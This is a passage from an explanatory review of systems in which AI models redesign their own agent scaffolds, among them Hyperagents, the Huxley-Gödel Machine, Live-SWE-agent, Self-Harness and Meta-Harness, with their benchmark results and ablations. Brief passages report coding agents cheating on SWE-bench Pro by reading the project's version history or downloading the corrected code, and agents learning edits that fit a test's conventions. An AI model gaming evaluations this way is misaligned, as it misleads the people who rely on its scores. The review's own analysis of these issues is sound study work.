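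Five runs also limit what a significance test can show. Zhang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which pairs up results and ranks the differences by size. Suppose they compared five pairs of runs and tested only whether Hyperagents is better. If the two methods were equal, each pair would be as likely to favour one as the other, so Hyperagents would win all five with a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. If it lost just one pair, even by the smallest margin, the probability of a result at least that good would be 2/32, or 6.3%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The advantage may well be real, but establishing it would take a much larger experiment.

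The robots' behaviour is more informative than their scores. The obvious way to reward a robot for raising its torso is by torso height, and a robot trained with that reward stands as tall as it can and scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the robot must first crouch, which temporarily lowers its torso. The customised DGM often wrote rewards that led to standing, and its median score was also 0.348. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that led to jumping, though it had practised only on walking.

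In paper review, Hyperagents also beat, by 8 points, a reviewer that people had built for the AI Scientist-v2, a system that writes research papers. This reviewer makes a single model call with a conference's review form and an instruction to reject when unsure. Nobody had tuned it on these papers, while Hyperagents had 100 training papers with known outcomes and another 100 for choosing among agents, so the lead is modest evidence of better design.

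### Measuring the ability to improve

A higher task score doesn't reveal whether the meta agent has become better at making improvements. To measure this separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k. A meta agent M starts with a task agent A and uses a search method G to produce up to k new task agents, A₁ to Aₖ. On a set of tasks T,

imp@k(M, A, G, T) = maxᵢ score(Aᵢ, T) − score(A, T)

M stays the same throughout, so the result reflects the skill it already had. In the experiments, k is 50. The researchers pick the best new agent by its validation score and then measure its gain on the test, so that lucky test results don't inflate the reported gain.

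The researchers took hyperagents from the searches on papers and robots and ran them on olympiad grading, a new task for them. From each of the five runs, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had the highest average gain in score, counting a child's gain at 60%, a grandchild's at 36% and so on.

The chosen hyperagents initially scored 0.0 at grading. After 50 rounds, their best new task agents had a median score of 0.630, so imp@50 was 0.630. Both the seed and the agents from the customised DGM had an imp@50 of 0.0. The hand-written prompt had helped the DGM agents with papers and robots, but they had not learned a way of improving that carried over to grading.

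A hyperagent brings both its meta agent and its task agent to the new task, so either could explain the gain. To separate them, the researchers removed the code changes to one part or the other before the search:

| Part transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
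| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. This is the paper's best evidence that a model can improve both a particular scaffold and the procedure for improving scaffolds.

It is harder to tell what the meta agents had learned. Zhang and colleagues point to features the meta agents wrote for themselves, such as a record of scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, a meta agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and proposed combining its critical reasoning with generation 64's balance. But the ablation transfers each meta agent whole, so it cannot separate the effects of these features from those of simpler ones. Grading scores also start at zero because of the output format, so a meta agent that had only learned to read the test results and fix the format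 would make a large gain.

A longer experiment suggests that much of the benefit is a head start. When hyperagents could keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those transferred from the earlier searches reached 0.640 and those that began from the seed reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. The transferred hyperagents had also reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with their meta agents fixed, so the longer search with self-editing added very little.

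Human work was still a useful starting point. ProofAutoGrader, a grader consisting of one detailed human-written prompt, scored 0.670 on the same test. A search that started from ProofAutoGrader and used a transferred meta agent produced a grader that scored 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader recognised more partly correct solutions but fewer fully correct ones.

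### The Huxley-Gödel Machine: better parent selection by hand

Hyperagents left parent selection largely as the DGM had it. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, concentrated on that part and redesigned it themselves. They argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) gives each agent a score based on its clade:

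clade score = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 of 10 each, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its children solve 6 and 7. A's clade score is 12/30, or 0.40, and B's is 17/30, or 0.57, so HGM is more likely to build on B even though A did better on its own. For each agent, HGM draws a random number from a distribution centred near the agent's clade score, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider for clades with few results, which gives them a chance of being picked even if their early scores are low.

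HGM also separates testing from editing. The DGM tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine. HGM assigns one task at a time, mostly to promising agents. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this rule allows about 55 agents.

Wang and colleagues tested their argument by checking how well each system's measure for selecting parents predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.285 for the DGM and 0.778 for HGM on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 0.383 and 0.626 on Polyglot. They left the most closely related results out of HGM's prediction so that it wouldn't contain part of the answer. Each correlation comes from that system's own search, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the differences are large.

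The gains in final scores are smaller. HGM beat the DGM by two tasks on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, both started from the same seed agent, which scored 20.3%, and HGM reached 30.5% while the DGM reached 27.1%. In a larger search over all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the resulting agent solved 40.1%, the seed 34.8% and the human-built SWE-agent 39.6%. The agent thus matched a leading human design, with a lead of about one task.

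HGM's connection to Schmidhuber's original machine is theoretical. Wang and colleagues prove that someone who knew exactly how good each clade would become could make the same decisions as a Gödel Machine, provided that tests are repeatable, proofs consume no resources and only the final agent counts. HGM only estimates how good each clade will become, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

Comparing HGM with the preliminary experiment in *Hyperagents* helps in assessing the objection that human designers supply the intelligence. HGM's human designers noticed that the scores of an agent's descendants are a better guide than the agent's own score, and they built a faster search on that insight. None of the selection rules printed in *Hyperagents* that the hyperagents wrote uses descendants' scores. Zhang and colleagues used such scores only in their own rule for choosing which hyperagents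 to transfer.

People have continued to redesign the search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps HGM's selection rule and adds two ways of preparing an edit. One compares an agent's attempts at several tasks to find recurring faults. The other compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from a different branch. With these additions, the search raised the Polyglot score of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. But a hyperagent can come up with such comparisons without being told to, as the meta agent did in its note about combining generations 55 and 64.

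### How far the claims go

Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The tasks, base models and evaluation were fixed, and progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest the fixed tasks may be why progress levelled off, but have not tested this.

The paper also acknowledges that its comparisons equalized the number of rounds, not the amount of computation. A hyperagent may call the model more often as it develops, so some of its advantage could come from extra calls. The paper-review score measures agreement with past decisions, not review quality, and GPT-4o may have memorized some of the published outcomes. The robot experiments cover one robot and two goals.

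### The seven human inputs in Hyperagents

Hyperagents allows a broader choice of tasks than the DGM because success at a task no longer has to make the agent a better programmer. People still picked tasks that could be scored automatically. They also chose to run the paper and robotics tasks together and to select parent agents by their average score.

The evaluator supplied a great deal of human judgement, because the search corrected its agents using past conference decisions, which reflect the views of many reviewers. In one run, an agent accepted 94% of papers and was right in only 52% of its decisions. The meta agent responded with a new prompt that aimed to accept about 40%. This correction is sensible, but it brings the agent's acceptance rate closer to the sample's and doesn't necessarily make the agent a better judge of research.

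The search can change any of the Python code, and the designers supply only a shell and an editor. The seed agent contains no knowledge of reviewing, robots or grading. Its simplicity keeps the human contribution small but also makes the later gains look larger.

The meta agent's instructions are one line long, shorter than in any of the earlier systems. The hyperagents had to work out for themselves what the DGM's designers had written into o1's prompt. People still wrote the search loop, including its archive and parent selection. When the researchers removed the archive, the median paper-review score fell to 0.0.

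The base models therefore had to supply more of the method. The checklists and decision rules in the evolved reviewer resemble existing review forms, and the selection rules resemble a published algorithm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have learned all of these from human text, though it had to decide when they were useful.

For the final report, people chose the baselines and wrote the rule for picking which hyperagents to transfer. They included the hand-customised DGM, a stronger baseline than the unmodified DGM, and reported that they could not show that the hyperagents significantly outperformed it.

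## Live-SWE-agent and Self-Harness: models that revise their own scaffolds

The earlier systems all search for a scaffold before anyone uses it, and part of the design usually comes from a different model than the one that attempts the tasks. In Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent writes its own tools while it works on a problem, with no search beforehand. Self-Harness still searches, but the model that attempts the tasks edits its own scaffold without help from a stronger model.

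### Tools written during the task

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, built their system on mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold of about 100 lines that gives a model a shell and no other tools. The agent works through each software problem in a loop:

1. The model reads the problem report, explains its next move and issues one shell command. The command may inspect or change the project, run a test, save a new Python script as a tool, or run a tool saved earlier.
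2. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, with a reminder to consider whether a new tool would help.
3. The loop repeats until the model submits a solution or reaches the limit of 250 steps or $3.

The agent discards its tools after each problem, so it starts every problem with only the shell. The loop and the prompt never change. Xia and colleagues describe tool-making as a first step towards an agent that could rewrite its whole scaffold.

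The prompt largely specifies the first tool to build, with the instruction that the model "should at least create a simple edit tool" to use instead of shell commands. It also states that tools need not be general and includes the outline of a Python script for the model to fill in. Better file editing was one of the main discoveries in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, but here people put the idea in the prompt.

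The model still has to design the tool. One tool it wrote can replace, insert or delete text, and prints a warning if it can't find the text to replace. The standard shell command for such edits, `sed`, reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent can proceed as if it had fixed a bug.

Other tools depended less on the prompt. One problem came from Open Library, an online book catalogue that stores records in a library format called MARC. Some of these files are binary, so a model can't read them directly in the shell. The model wrote a script that loads a record with the project's own code and prints its language fields. No designer of a general coding agent would have included such a tool, and the need for it only became clear after the model had started on the problem.

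### Scores, ablations and weaker models

On SWE-bench Verified, Live-SWE-agent scored higher than plain mini-SWE-agent with all four base models:

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 → $0.48 |

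The gains are 16 to 24 problems out of 500. Chance can move a single score by about 2 percentage points, and the mini-SWE-agent scores come from earlier published runs, but all four scores improved, which is unlikely to be luck.

Xia and colleagues tested only Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 harder problems in four programming languages. The model solved 45.8% of them with Live-SWE-agent and 43.6% with SWE-agent. SWE-agent has nearly 7,000 lines of code and handmade tools for viewing and editing, so the tools the model wrote for itself at least matched the human ones.

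An ablation on 50 Verified problems shows a much larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.0% in plain mini-SWE-agent, 64.0% with the instruction to make tools, and 76.0% with both the instruction and the reminder after each command. But the same model gained only 4.8 points on all 500 problems, so this sample probably exaggerates the benefit. Oddly, the reminder added 12 points while the number of tools per problem rose only from 2.92 to 3.28. The researchers think the reminder leads to tools that suit the problem better. Since 12 points is six problems, chance may account for part of that gain.

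The ablation compares different prompts for a model with the same abilities. In plain mini-SWE-agent, the model can also save a script and run it, and the standard instructions recommend writing one to reproduce the bug. The gain therefore measures the effect of a few human-written paragraphs that tell the model to make more use of an ability it already had.

Weaker models did not benefit on the same 50 problems. GPT-5 Mini went from 60.0% to 58.0%, a difference of one problem, and GPT-5 Nano fell from 44.0% to 14.0%. Nano did not understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. The system does not check whether making a tool was a good idea, so a model with poor judgement can waste its whole budget.

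The researchers also compared Live-SWE-agent with three systems that search for a better scaffold beforehand. On the 60 Verified problems already used to compare the two Gödel machines, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0%, five problems more than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the better of the two. SICA solved 50.0%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's search took 512 hours of computation and the Darwin Gödel Machine's took 1,231, while Live-SWE-agent needed no prior search. Writing new tools for each problem adds about $0.12 per problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the added cost would reach the $22,000 spent on the Darwin Gödel Machine's search only after more than 180,000 problems.

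The comparison of scores is less informative because it leaves out mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that Live-SWE-agent starts from. On the full benchmark, mini-SWE-agent alone solved 59.8% of the problems even with GPT-5 Mini, so much of Live-SWE-agent's lead over the searched agents may come from that starting scaffold.

Later runs with newer models have mostly failed to reproduce the gain over mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) includes both scaffolds as baselines for a system of its own, on 436 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and 107 from the Python part of SWE-bench Pro:

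| Base model | Verified: mini | Verified: Live | Pro: mini | Pro: Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 72.5% | 55.1% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.4% | 67.4% | 44.9% | 40.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% | 74.3% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 75.2% | 72.2% | 57.9% | 52.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 75.5% | 72.7% | 48.6% | 55.1% |
| Average | 73.7% | 71.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% |

On Verified, tool-making lowered the average by about 2 points. On Pro, it helped three models and hurt two. The individual Pro differences are hard to trust, because the order reversed in five repeated runs on 50 Pro problems with GPT-5.4 mini. In those runs, Live-SWE-agent scored 45.2% and mini-SWE-agent scored 42.4%.

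*AgentSPEX* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline on the full Verified set. With Claude Opus 4.5, Live-SWE-agent scored 78.0% and mini-SWE-agent 76.8%. With Opus 4.6, they scored 71.2% and 75.6%. Both teams had their own systems to promote, but that gave them no reason to favour one baseline over the other. Perhaps newer models already edit files competently from the shell, so telling them to build an edit tool first only uses up steps. Neither team tested this explanation.

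### How much a minimal scaffold achieves

The strong results for mini-SWE-agent also challenge the smuggled-intelligence objection, because the less a model relies on its scaffold, the less credit the scaffold's designers can claim. This is true whether or not models can design scaffolds themselves.

Claude Opus 4.5 leads the SWE-bench leaderboard that runs every model with only a shell, scoring 76.8% on Verified, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 50.0% on part of this benchmark with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So better models have added more than its search did, though some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data.

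Commercial scaffolds don't always do better. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, with both running GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 1.1, a set of command-line tasks, mini-SWE-agent solved 44 of 80 and Codex CLI solved 39. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software problems, mini-SWE-agent solved 168 and Codex CLI solved 172.

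The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, found larger gaps on SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex CLI with Terminus-2, another scaffold that provides only a command line:

| Base model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The two smaller models depend heavily on the scaffold. This may be because Codex CLI is well designed, or because OpenAI trained the models to use its tools. Anthropic's models show no such dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported.

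Shell access also makes cheating easier. CAIS found that agents could look up the fix in the project's version history or download the corrected code. It hid the history and blocked GitHub for its own runs, but a minimal scaffold without these safeguards may score too high.

Human design can still add a lot on harder problems. *SWE-Doctor* leaves mini-SWE-agent unchanged but gives it a diagnosis to start from. A model first lists the requirements in the bug report, writes a test for each and runs the tests in a debugger to trace the fault. This procedure raised the average score by only 2.0 points on Verified but by 8.9 on Pro, far more than self-written tools did. It also cost more, at $0.64 per Pro problem compared with $0.52.

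The count of a hundred lines of code leaves out mini-SWE-agent's prompt, which does contain human advice. The recommended workflow is to read the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a script, edit the code, run the script again and test unusual cases. Any experienced programmer would give the same advice, and it surely appears in the models' training data, so it can't account for much of a 76.8% score.

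### The three stages of Self-Harness

Live-SWE-agent never learns from one problem to the next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, have a model make lasting changes to its scaffold instead, in rounds of three stages:

1. **Find recurring failures.** The model attempts a set of "held-in" tasks. The system labels each failure with the reason the test rejected the result, the agent's behaviour that led there, and how that behaviour contributed. It groups failures whose labels match exactly. Two tasks that both ran out of time thus belong to different groups if one agent kept repeating a broken command and the other never stopped exploring.
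2. **Propose small edits.** The same model, running in its current scaffold, reads a summary of the groups along with records of what already works and which edits it has tried. It proposes several different edits, each narrow and aimed at one kind of failure.
3. **Test for regressions.** Each edited scaffold attempts the held-in tasks and a second set of "held-out" tasks, normally twice each. The program keeps an edit only if neither set loses passes and at least one gains. It merges all the edits that qualify into the scaffold for the next round.

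Written as a rule, with Δ for the change in the number of passes, the program accepts an edit when

Δ(held-in) ≥ 0, Δ(held-out) ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0

An edit that gains six passes on the held-in tasks and loses one on the held-out tasks fails this test, even though it raises the total.

The model never sees the held-out tasks, so it can't write their answers into the scaffold. But the choice of which edits to keep depends partly on the scores on those tasks, so they aren't an independent final test. The rule also rejects any edit that lowers either score, which makes it less surprising that both scores rose in every experiment.

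Some useless edits will also get through. If an edit has no effect, chance moves each score up or down about equally often, so in roughly a quarter of cases neither score falls and the program keeps the edit.

### Nine combinations of model and benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the method with three models from Chinese developers, on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 180 from AppWorld. In AppWorld, agents carry out errands in simulated versions of apps such as the payment service Venmo. The table gives the share of attempts that passed before and after the search:

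| Benchmark and model | Held-in (%) | Held-out (%) | Overall gain (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0 → 50.0 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 11.7 | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1 → 36.0 | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.7 | 104% |
| Terminal-Bench: GLM-5 | 47.7 → 57.0 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 10.9 | 24% |
| SWE-bench: MiniMax M2.5 | 51.5 → 58.2 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 6.5 | 14% |
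| SWE-bench: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.1 → 42.5 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 22.0 | 113% |
| SWE-bench: GLM-5 | 53.7 → 58.2 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 3.5 | 7% |
| AppWorld: MiniMax M2.5 | 51.7 → 62.8 | 45.6 → 55.0 | 10.3 | 21% |
| AppWorld: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.0 → 60.0 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 29.7 | 132% |
| AppWorld: GLM-5 | 47.8 → 92.2 | 41.1 → 77.8 | 40.6 | 91% |

The headline gain of "up to 132%" is Qwen's on AppWorld, where its score rose 29.7 points from a low start. GLM-5 gained more points on the same benchmark (40.6), but its relative gain was smaller (91%). On SWE-bench, GLM-5's held-out gain was one extra pass in 66 attempts. Chance could easily produce a gain that small, but not a held-out gain of 36.7 points over 180 attempts on AppWorld.

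In Self-Harness, Qwen, the smallest of the three models, gained the most on two of the benchmarks. In Live-SWE-agent, the smallest model, GPT-5 Nano, lost the most. Self-Harness's regression tests may explain the difference. If a weak model proposes ten bad edits and one good one, the tests will discard most of the bad ones. Live-SWE-agent had no such filter for the tools GPT-5 Nano made.

### What the models changed

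On Terminal-Bench, each model ended up with a different set of edits:

- **MiniMax M2.5** now creates a first version of the required output file as early as possible. After 50 tool calls, the scaffold tells it to stop, summarise what it knows and take the smallest remaining step. Another edit corrects the label that it uses for images.
- **Qwen3.5-35B-A3B** checks for missing software before it starts, never repeats a failed command unchanged, and takes at most three exploratory steps in a row. When a tool reports an error, the scaffold adds an urgent reminder to create the missing file.
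- **GLM-5** installs programs so that they remain available in later shell sessions, and moves on to building and testing if it has explored for too long without producing anything.

One of Qwen's tasks shows the kind of failure that prompted these edits. Qwen had to write a program that extracts data from a file. It wrote one, failed several times to modify it, then deleted it and stopped. With the new scaffold, it wrote the program again, corrected it and checked the output.

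These edits fit the models' recorded failures, but the researchers did not test any model with another model's scaffold. Qwen's rules might have helped GLM-5 just as much, so the experiments don't establish that each model needs its own scaffold.

On AppWorld the edits were much more alike. All three models learned to read every page of a long list before acting on it. In one task, MiniMax had to request money from dinner guests who had not yet paid. At first it missed the earlier payments and billed all seven guests. With the new scaffold, it found that four had paid, and it billed only the other three.

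All three also learned to return no answer when a task asks only for an action, because AppWorld fails an agent that adds an unnecessary comment. This rule is a convention of the test and has little to do with running errands well. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much of GLM-5's gain came from this rule and how much from reading all the pages.

People had also prepared places for many of these edits. The starting scaffold has separate functions for the opening instruction, verification and error recovery, and empty lists for helper agents and skills. It also has a setting, initially switched off, that limits the number of tool messages. MiniMax set this limit to 50. The model detected that it was getting stuck and chose the number and the wording, but people had already included the limit as an option.

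### The seven human inputs in both systems

| Input | Live-SWE-agent | Self-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Software problems with tests | Terminal work, software problems and app errands, all with tests |
| Evaluator | Gives only the final score | Reveals failures and decides which edits stay |
| Search space and supplied parts | Any script, but a fixed loop and prompt | One file with labelled places for edits |
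| Seed agent | mini-SWE-agent | A short prompt with file and shell tools |
| Search procedure | Instruction and reminder to make tools | Failure labels, proposal rules and acceptance rule |
| Base model | Writes the tools | Proposes edits for itself |
| Final selection and reporting | Published scores as baselines | No untouched final test |

Live-SWE-agent is the only system so far in which no benchmark score guides the model's designs. The model can run a project's tests, but it never learns whether its solution passed the benchmark. Xia and colleagues, who wrote its prompt, did have scores. They say their experiments showed that the reminder was necessary, so they did some of the trial and error that a search would have done.

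EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues note that it relied on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules. In Self-Harness, tests do this without supervision, though people still had to write them. It's less clear who diagnoses the failures. In the paper's introduction, the agent groups them, but in the detailed description, an "evaluation system" labels them according to a scheme people designed.

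The seed for SWE-bench came with more specific advice than the one for Terminal-Bench. The agent was supposed to run the failing test named in the problem statement and submit only once that test passed. Agents don't normally see the tests that decide their score, so if the problem statement did name those tests, these results aren't comparable with other SWE-bench scores.

The instructions people wrote for Live-SWE-agent can't alone explain its results, because the same prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made GPT-5 Nano perform much worse. The stronger model had to know how to write an editor or a file reader and when it was worth writing one. It presumably learned this from human code. The edits in Self-Harness, such as checking for missing software and testing before submission, are also standard practice among programmers, and each model had to recognise which of them would address its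 own failures.

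## Meta-Harness and AutoHarness: scaffolds written from logs and environment feedback

Self-Harness sorts an agent's failures into groups before the model reads about them. Meta-Harness skips this step and gives the meta agent a folder with the complete logs of every earlier scaffold. In AutoHarness, from Google DeepMind, a model writes code that blocks illegal moves in games, and feedback from the games shows whether the code is right. In one variant, the code plays the game without a model.

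### A folder instead of search rules

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, treat scaffold design as an optimisation problem. For a given base model, they want the scaffold H* with the highest expected score:

H* = argmax_H E[r(τ, x)]

Here x is a task, τ is the record of everything the model and scaffold do on it, and r is the score that this record earns. "Argmax" means the H for which the expression is largest. The search works as follows:

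1. The program runs a few human-written seed scaffolds on a set of search tasks and saves each one's code, scores and full logs in a folder.
2. The meta agent, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, explores the folder with ordinary command-line tools. It then writes one or more new scaffolds, each a single Python file.
3. A quick check rejects scaffolds that don't run. The program scores the others and adds their code, scores and logs to the folder.
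4. After a fixed number of rounds, the program picks out the scaffolds that no other scaffold beats on both accuracy and length of prompt, and gives them a final test.

The logs stay in a folder because they are too long for a prompt. Scoring one scaffold can produce 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while the earlier methods Lee and colleagues reviewed used at most about 30,000 per step. In the search on terminal tasks, the meta agent opened a median of 82 files per round, about as many logs as code files.

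Meta-Harness has no rule for parent selection, so the meta agent may build on any earlier scaffold or start from scratch. Lee and colleagues give two reasons. They expect simple search rules to work badly, because a small change to what a scaffold remembers can affect the model many steps later. They also want the search to improve whenever coding agents do, without anyone redesigning it. They cite Sutton's essay in support. They believe coding agents only became good enough for this in early 2026.

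### The written instructions

The meta agent also receives a "skill", a page or two of instructions. Lee and colleagues call theirs minimal, and it covers where to save new scaffolds, how to inspect old ones and which files are off limits. But they also call the quality of this text "the strongest lever on whether the loop works", and recommend running several short searches just to debug it. In their experience, rewriting it affected the results more than changing the number of rounds. They acknowledge in a later workshop version that they did not measure how sensitive the results are to its wording.

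The skill released with the text classification code, *Meta-harness meta-harness*, gives the meta agent detailed search rules. It requires the agent to state three hypotheses, build a prototype of each, and then copy a top-performing scaffold and modify it. It also calls for a mix of exploration and exploitation, and for a different kind of change if the last three rounds all tried the same kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine had comparable rules in its code. People wrote these ones in English, so the model can apply them with some judgement.

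This may not be the exact text behind the published results. It demands three new scaffolds per round, while the paper's search produced two.

The skill for terminal tasks, *Meta-harness meta-harness-terminal-bench-2*, requires every new agent to extend the same human-written class and to test only one idea. It forbids any mention of particular benchmark tasks but allows general advice if it would help a human developer working on many unfamiliar tasks.

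### Text classification

In the first experiment, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B sorts short texts into categories. It receives labelled examples one at a time, and the scaffold selects what to store and what to show the model with each new case. The model must identify which chemicals react to form a given molecule in one dataset, which disease fits a list of symptoms in another, and which criminal charge fits a case description in a third.

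The seeds included two elaborate human designs. ACE has the model reflect on its experience and maintain a set of notes, and MCE builds up a library of written skills. The search ran for 20 rounds and produced 40 scaffolds. These are the test scores, in per cent:

| Scaffold | Chemistry | Diseases | Charges | Average | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.0 | 63.2 | 7.0 | 27.4 | 0 |
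| All examples in the prompt | 15.0 | 78.3 | 29.0 | 40.8 | 12,300 |
| MCE | 14.0 | 83.0 | 23.0 | 40.0 | 28,500 |
| ACE | 16.0 | 77.8 | 29.0 | 40.9 | 50,800 |
| Meta-Harness | 14.0 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 48.6 | 11,400 |

The new scaffold beats ACE by 7.7 points while adding less than a quarter as much text. About 70% of that lead comes from the criminal charges task, and the new scaffold does slightly worse than ACE in chemistry. ACE was also a weaker baseline than its reputation suggests, since it scored only 0.1 points more than putting all the examples in the prompt.

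The winning scaffold's prompt lists every possible label, then gives the most relevant example of each, then shows pairs of very similar examples with different labels. The pairs highlight the details that separate one charge from another. On nine datasets that the search had not used, this scaffold averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE and 67.0% with no examples.

The released skill mentions both of the winner's more distinctive ideas, giving "contrastive pairs" as an example of a good new mechanism and "balance label coverage" as an example of an acceptable general rule. People may have written these hints before the search, in which case they suggested much of the winning design, or added them afterwards to record what the search had found. The text has evidently changed since the experiment, so we can't tell from it which came first.

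### Full logs, summaries and scores

Lee and colleagues repeated this search with less information in the folder. They also compared it with other methods that used the same model as the designer and the same number of evaluations. OpenEvolve evolves programs by having a model edit promising ones, and TTT-Discover uses a formula to choose which earlier solution to reuse. The scores are for all the scaffolds each method proposed, measured on the search tasks:

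| Method | Median scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts from the seeds | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| TTT-Discover | 34.1 | 45.6 |
| Folder with code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Folder with code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Folder with code, scores and full logs | 50.0 | 56.7 |

With full logs, even the median scaffold beat the best one from any other method. Summaries written by a model did not help, perhaps because they left out details that would have explained failures. A better summariser might have kept those details, so the experiment doesn't prove that the meta agent needs every log.

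These results help to explain why El and colleagues found no benefit from Meta Agent Search's archive, which held only code and scores. Here, the best scaffold from the folder with code and scores also did slightly worse than the best independent attempt. With full logs, the search scored 12.5 points higher than independent attempts, which is a wide margin, though the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated searches. So an archive can help a strong model if the model can find out why earlier designs failed, which makes the historical argument from Sutton and Clune somewhat stronger again.

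### Retrieval for olympiad maths

The second experiment gives a model access to 535,356 solved maths problems. For each new problem, the scaffold picks a few solved ones to put in the prompt. The search tried 109 scaffolds over 40 rounds with GPT-OSS-20B as the base model. Lee and colleagues then ran the best scaffold on 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

They compared it with two standard ways of finding similar problems. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. Dense retrieval turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for lists that are close together. The scores are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three attempts:

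| Base model | No retrieval | BM25 | Dense, five examples | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.0 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.8 | 29.2 | 28.3 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6 | 32.8 | 37.1 | 34.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 46.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 50.6 |
| Average | 34.1 | 37.5 | 38.1 | 38.8 |

The paper's headline gain is 4.7 points over no retrieval. Plain BM25 gains 3.4 points, so the search added 1.3 to a method that people designed long ago. The paper also describes all five models as held out, but one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, guided the search. On the other four, the new scaffold averages 35.8 and dense retrieval averages 35.9.

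The scaffold is more sophisticated than these small gains suggest. It sorts problems by keyword into combinatorics, geometry, number theory and everything else, and follows a different procedure for each. For combinatorics, it finds 20 candidates with BM25, removes near-duplicates, ranks the rest by similarity and difficulty, and keeps three. For geometry, it uses one hard reference problem and the two closest matches. The meta agent made the scaffold by merging two earlier ones, one better at geometry and the other at combinatorics.

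### Terminal tasks

Lee and colleagues used the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 for the third experiment. The search started from two strong human-written agents, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. Terminus-KIRA comes from the Korean company KRAFTON, which employs one of the paper's co-authors.

According to the search log, six attempts in a row failed to improve on KIRA, which scored 64.4% in this set-up:

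- The first two combined plausible bug fixes with a rewritten prompt, and scored 58.9% and 57.8%.
- Before the third, the meta agent noted that both failures shared the new prompt, which told the agent to clean up after itself. It concluded that the agent was deleting files it still needed. It tested the bug fixes without the new prompt and scored 63.3%.
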